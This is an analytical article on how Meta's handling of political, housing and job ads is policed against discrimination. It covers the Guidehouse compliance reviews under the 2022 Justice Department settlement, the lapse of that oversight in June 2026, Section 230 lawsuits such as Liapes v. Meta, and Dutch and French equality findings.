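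Some advertisers who fail to declare an ad to the platform are not trying to hide what it is. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) found many undeclared political ads on Facebook during Brazil's 2018 election. A few of them carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires, so voters could see that they were political. A search for the disclaimer's wording would probably have found these ads.

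There is little sign that detection has improved. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems missed 92.3 per cent of undeclared political ads in the EU. Meta has since banned political ads there, so any that still run are undeclared. If the estimate still held, Meta would miss most of them. The ban therefore works mainly because established parties obey it.

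These rates probably overstate how many job ads Meta misses. Deciding whether an ad about energy prices is political takes judgement, while most job ads ask people to apply for a job. Still, Meta has missed some obvious ones. The Verge Today describes a job ad that Tenderness Health Care, a Wisconsin care agency, placed in May 2020. The agency asked Facebook not to show the ad to anyone over 54 and to aim it at people with an "African American multicultural affinity". Facebook's pop-up explaining why a user was seeing the ad listed both choices. Facebook had banned age targeting in job ads five months earlier and returned an error to employers who tried it, so the agency had probably not declared that this was a job ad.

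In April 2021 The Markup, an American newsroom that collected ads from a paid panel of Facebook users, reported that companies were still targeting credit card ads by age. Both reports are now old, and they show that detection failed but not how often.

Under the 2022 settlement, Meta had to check a sample of housing ads every four months and tell the Department of Justice and the outside reviewer how many it had missed and how many it had wrongly flagged. These counts are better evidence of how accurately Meta identifies housing ads than the studies of political ads, which provide only indirect evidence. The agreement did not require anyone to publish the counts, though doing so would reveal no user's data and no trade secret of much value.

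An undeclared ad is also harder for outsiders to find. As Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out, the political ads Facebook missed disappeared from its public archive. The searchable page of housing ads Facebook promised in 2019 has the same weakness, because it can include only ads that Facebook knows are about housing.

### What Guidehouse could see

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department approved the firm. The settlement required a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness that neither side had hired or consulted in the case. A reviewer paid by the company it reviews has some reason to avoid conflict with it. The government's right to reject Meta's candidate reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

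For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a scrambled identification number, the make-up of the eligible audience, the number of impressions each group received, and Meta's variance figure. It then recalculated the variances and counted the ads within each limit. In its October 2024 report, Guidehouse's results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures.

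This check would catch errors in Meta's arithmetic or results that Meta had misreported, but not errors in the counts themselves. If Meta's software had recorded some men as women, Guidehouse would have reproduced the mistake.

Guidehouse did test some of the earlier steps. Meta estimates the make-up of each eligible audience from a sample, usually of 6,000 people, and Guidehouse used invented data to confirm that the sampling was consistent with chance. Sample size matters because the stricter limit allows a variance of only 5 per cent. A sample of 4,500, the smallest Meta normally expects, can misstate a group's share by about 1.5 percentage points, and a sample of 385 can misstate it by 5 points, as much as the limit itself. Some of Meta's daily samples were 385 or smaller. Guidehouse calculated the most that these small samples could have made Meta's results look better, and found that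 Meta would still have met every target after allowing for this.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2023 that Guidehouse would "investigate and verify" Meta's compliance. Guidehouse did verify compliance, but "investigate" overstated its role. As Imana and colleagues note, it ran no test ads and received no information about what the correction cost advertisers. The settlement let it request any information it considered necessary to verify that Meta met the agreed targets, and if Meta refused, the dispute could eventually go to the court. But those targets covered neither cost nor the number of people reached. The settlement did not stop Guidehouse from buying ads as any advertiser can, which is how Imana and colleagues ran their test.

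### The reports stop appearing

The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports. Guidehouse found that Meta had met the targets in every one.

| Housing ads that ran in | Date of Guidehouse's report | Noted on Meta's VRS page |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2023 | 29 June 2023 | Yes |
| May to August 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Yes |
| September to December 2023 | 1 March 2024 | No |
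| January to April 2024 | 28 June 2024 | No |
| May to August 2024 | 30 October 2024, updated 19 December | No |
| September 2024 to April 2026 (five periods) | None listed | No |

Judging by the timing of earlier reports, the sixth was due around the end of February 2025. The Justice Department last updated its case page on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, and its page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* is dated 24 January. Guidehouse may have kept sending reports that were not published, since the settlement required it to send them only to Meta and the government. A Freedom of Information Act request would probably show whether it did, although Meta could have marked parts of the reports as confidential.

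Meta had stopped posting updates earlier. In December 2023, when the second report came out, Meta promised to post later ones on the same page "on an ongoing basis". Guidehouse issued three favourable reports in 2024, but in July 2026 the December 2023 entry was still the latest on the page. Meta had no reason to hide the 2024 reports, so neglect is the most likely explanation.

### What a missed target would have cost

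According to the published reports, Meta never faced the consequences of missing a target, which would have come slowly. After one failure, the reviewer had to work with Meta "in good faith", and Meta had to explain the cause and how it planned to fix it. The government could start the formal dispute process only after two failures in a row, and that process began with at least 60 days of talks. If Meta had begun missing targets in January, Guidehouse would have reported the second failure in late October, and the government could not have gone to the judge until about the end of December.

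The judge could then have imposed "any remedy authorized by law or equity", which might have included strict orders about how the system worked. But the settlement set no fine for missing a target, and its only penalty, $115,054, was for the original allegations. If Meta had delivered ads unevenly for a year and a court had then ordered it to improve, it would have paid very little.

A breach of the targeting limits would have been easier to prove, because anyone with an ad account could have shown that the age filter was back. The government could also have acted faster, because it could give notice at once.

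### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight of the settlement has almost certainly ended. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) gave the settlement's end date as 27 June 2026, and the court could enforce the agreement only until then. The two sides could have jointly asked for an extension, but none appears on the department's pages or Meta's. The department's pages are too old to show whether there was one. A month before the deadline, Law360's *United States Of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), which tracks the lawsuit, listed no news story later than January 2023. Still, an extension is unlikely, given the administration's opposition to disparate-impact claims.

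Even if the reviews continued, probably nobody checked the housing ads that ran in May and June 2026, the last weeks of the settlement. Guidehouse's reports on ads from January to April came out in the last days of June in both 2023 and 2024. On the same timetable, its final report would have covered ads only through April and come out just as the settlement ended.

Since the agreement ended, Meta no longer has to correct the delivery of housing ads, report its detection errors, or give the government 30 days to object to a new targeting option. Meta had to keep the information it gave Guidehouse only while the agreement lasted, so it may now delete that record unless another law or a lawsuit requires otherwise. Deleting it would be a loss, because it contains the make-up of the audience for every sizeable American housing ad over more than three years.

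The end of the settlement also ended the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations. The government had given up only the claims it held when the settlement took effect in June 2022, so a future administration could sue over how Meta has delivered housing ads since then.

Nothing suggests that Meta has dropped the targeting limits. Its policy on discriminatory practices requires advertisers to declare housing, job and finance ads and to use only approved targeting options. The policy does not mention VRS. In July, Meta's page about VRS still described it in the present tense, with no notice of withdrawal, but the text dated from 2023. Meta has not confirmed on either page that VRS still runs, or for which categories. In 2023, VRS covered American housing, job and credit ads, and Meta planned to add Canadian housing and job ads that October.

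Anyone could check whether Meta has switched the correction off by repeating the test in which Imana and colleagues ran identical ads with and without the housing label, on budgets that totalled $1,440. If the labelled and unlabelled ads reached equally skewed audiences, that would mean it had.

### Section 230 and the private lawsuits

Without federal oversight, private plaintiffs and local laws matter more, and their first obstacle is usually Section 230, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection does not cover information that the website helped to develop, even in part. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, was not protected for a form that made users state their sex and whether they had children, but was protected for a box in which users could write whatever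 they liked.

An ad platform resembles both the form and the box, because the advertiser writes the ad but the platform designs the audience options and chooses who sees it.

In *Liapes v. Meta*, Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a California appeals court revived it in September 2023. The court held that, if her allegations were true, Section 230 did not protect Facebook, because the company had contributed to the discrimination by designing the targeting tools and using age and sex in its delivery system. Three months earlier, a federal appeals court had revived a housing case, *Vargas v. Facebook*, on similar reasoning about the targeting tools.

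The *Liapes* ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether Facebook had discriminated. It is still the more useful precedent for people who never saw an ad, because it covers ad delivery as well as targeting menus. Its reasoning is strongest where the software used a person's age or sex directly. Meta has since said that it removes such inputs from its models for housing, job and credit ads, so a new plaintiff would have to argue that software that learns from behaviour also "develops" the discrimination.

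California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, under which Liapes sued, sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation, so 29 violations would cost Meta more than the 2022 federal penalty. Potential damages to a class of thousands of users give Meta a much stronger reason to check its ad delivery than the settlement did.

Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland held that the law barred a claim over how Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts. The judge who dismissed the scam real-estate case in June 2026 sits in Maryland. A platform's legal risk for the same delivery system may therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues, at least until the Supreme Court takes up the question.

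*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* avoids the federal retreat from disparate impact by relying on local law. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, DC, sued in the city's court in February 2025, alleging that Meta steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. Imana and colleagues had measured the same pattern in their college audit. Washington's human rights law covers practices with a discriminatory effect, and the judge declined to dismiss the case. College ads are not in a Special Ad Category, so neither side could base its case on whether Meta had followed its targeting limits.

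### A complaint the public cannot follow

Real Women in Trucking, a group of women lorry drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in December 2022. It accused Facebook of steering job ads by sex and age, the same problem as in Columbus and in the same trade.

A complainant can publicise a charge, but federal law forbids the EEOC to disclose the charge or its investigation unless the case goes to court, so outsiders cannot follow its progress. In September 2025 the commission told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The truckers' charge may have survived if the commission treated it as a claim of intentional discrimination. Even if the commission closed it, the drivers could ask for permission to sue Meta themselves. They would then face the unsettled question of whether Title VII applies to an ad platform.

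### The Dutch and French findings

Two European equality bodies have concluded that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates. Both relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought job ads in several countries and aimed them at adults of both sexes. The group found that Facebook showed the ads according to gender stereotypes.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. The French Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It recommended that Meta change its system and gave the company three months to report back.

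Neither finding binds Meta, and neither body can fine it. A Dutch or French court could still give the relevant finding weight in a later lawsuit, but it would have to examine the evidence itself.

Both bodies accepted outsiders' tests as enough reason to require an explanation from the company. American plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can make a platform hand over evidence. The European approach is easier for people who never saw an ad, because they seldom have inside evidence. The tests were weaker than the American paired audits, because the lopsided audience of a single job ad may partly reflect the price of reaching women.

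Meta has announced its correction, VRS, only for the United States and Canada, so European job seekers had the targeting limits without it. The Dutch and French bodies found discrimination under this arrangement.

### What each enforcer could do

| Enforcer | What it could see | What it could order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reviewers | The ad, its targeting and the page it links to | Pause the ad until the advertiser corrects it | A delay |
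| Guidehouse, 2023 to 2026 | Totals for each housing ad, supplied by Meta | Nothing; it reported to Meta and the government | None |
| Federal court in New York, until June 2026 | Whatever the parties brought to it | Any lawful remedy for a breach | None fixed in advance |
| California courts (*Liapes*) | Internal documents and testimony, if the case goes far enough | Changes to the system, and damages | At least $4,000 per violation |
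| Washington, DC, court (*Equal Rights Center*) | The same | Changes to the system, and damages | Depends on the harm proved |
| EEOC | Documents it demands during an investigation | Nothing by itself; it can negotiate or go to court | Only through a settlement or a court |
| Dutch and French equality bodies | Complaints, outside tests and the company's answers | Nothing; they issue findings and recommendations | None |

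The enforcers with the most detailed data had the least power to punish breaches. Guidehouse saw figures on every sizeable housing ad but could only report them. The California courts can award large sums, but only after a plaintiff obtains the evidence. The Justice Department came closest to having both detailed data and the power to punish, and it used that position to negotiate the 2022 settlement.

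None of these enforcers has taken action over a restriction on generative ad features. The 2019 and 2022 settlements covered targeting and delivery, and the later complaints concern who saw an ad. Meta chose to withhold its generative tools, so nobody else can enforce that rule against an advertiser, or against Meta if Meta stops applying it.

A consumer-protection agency could act if Meta falsely told the public that lenders could not use one of its tools. Meta's 2023 statement was definite enough to support such a case, but its wording since then has been vaguer and leaves an agency almost nothing to prove false.
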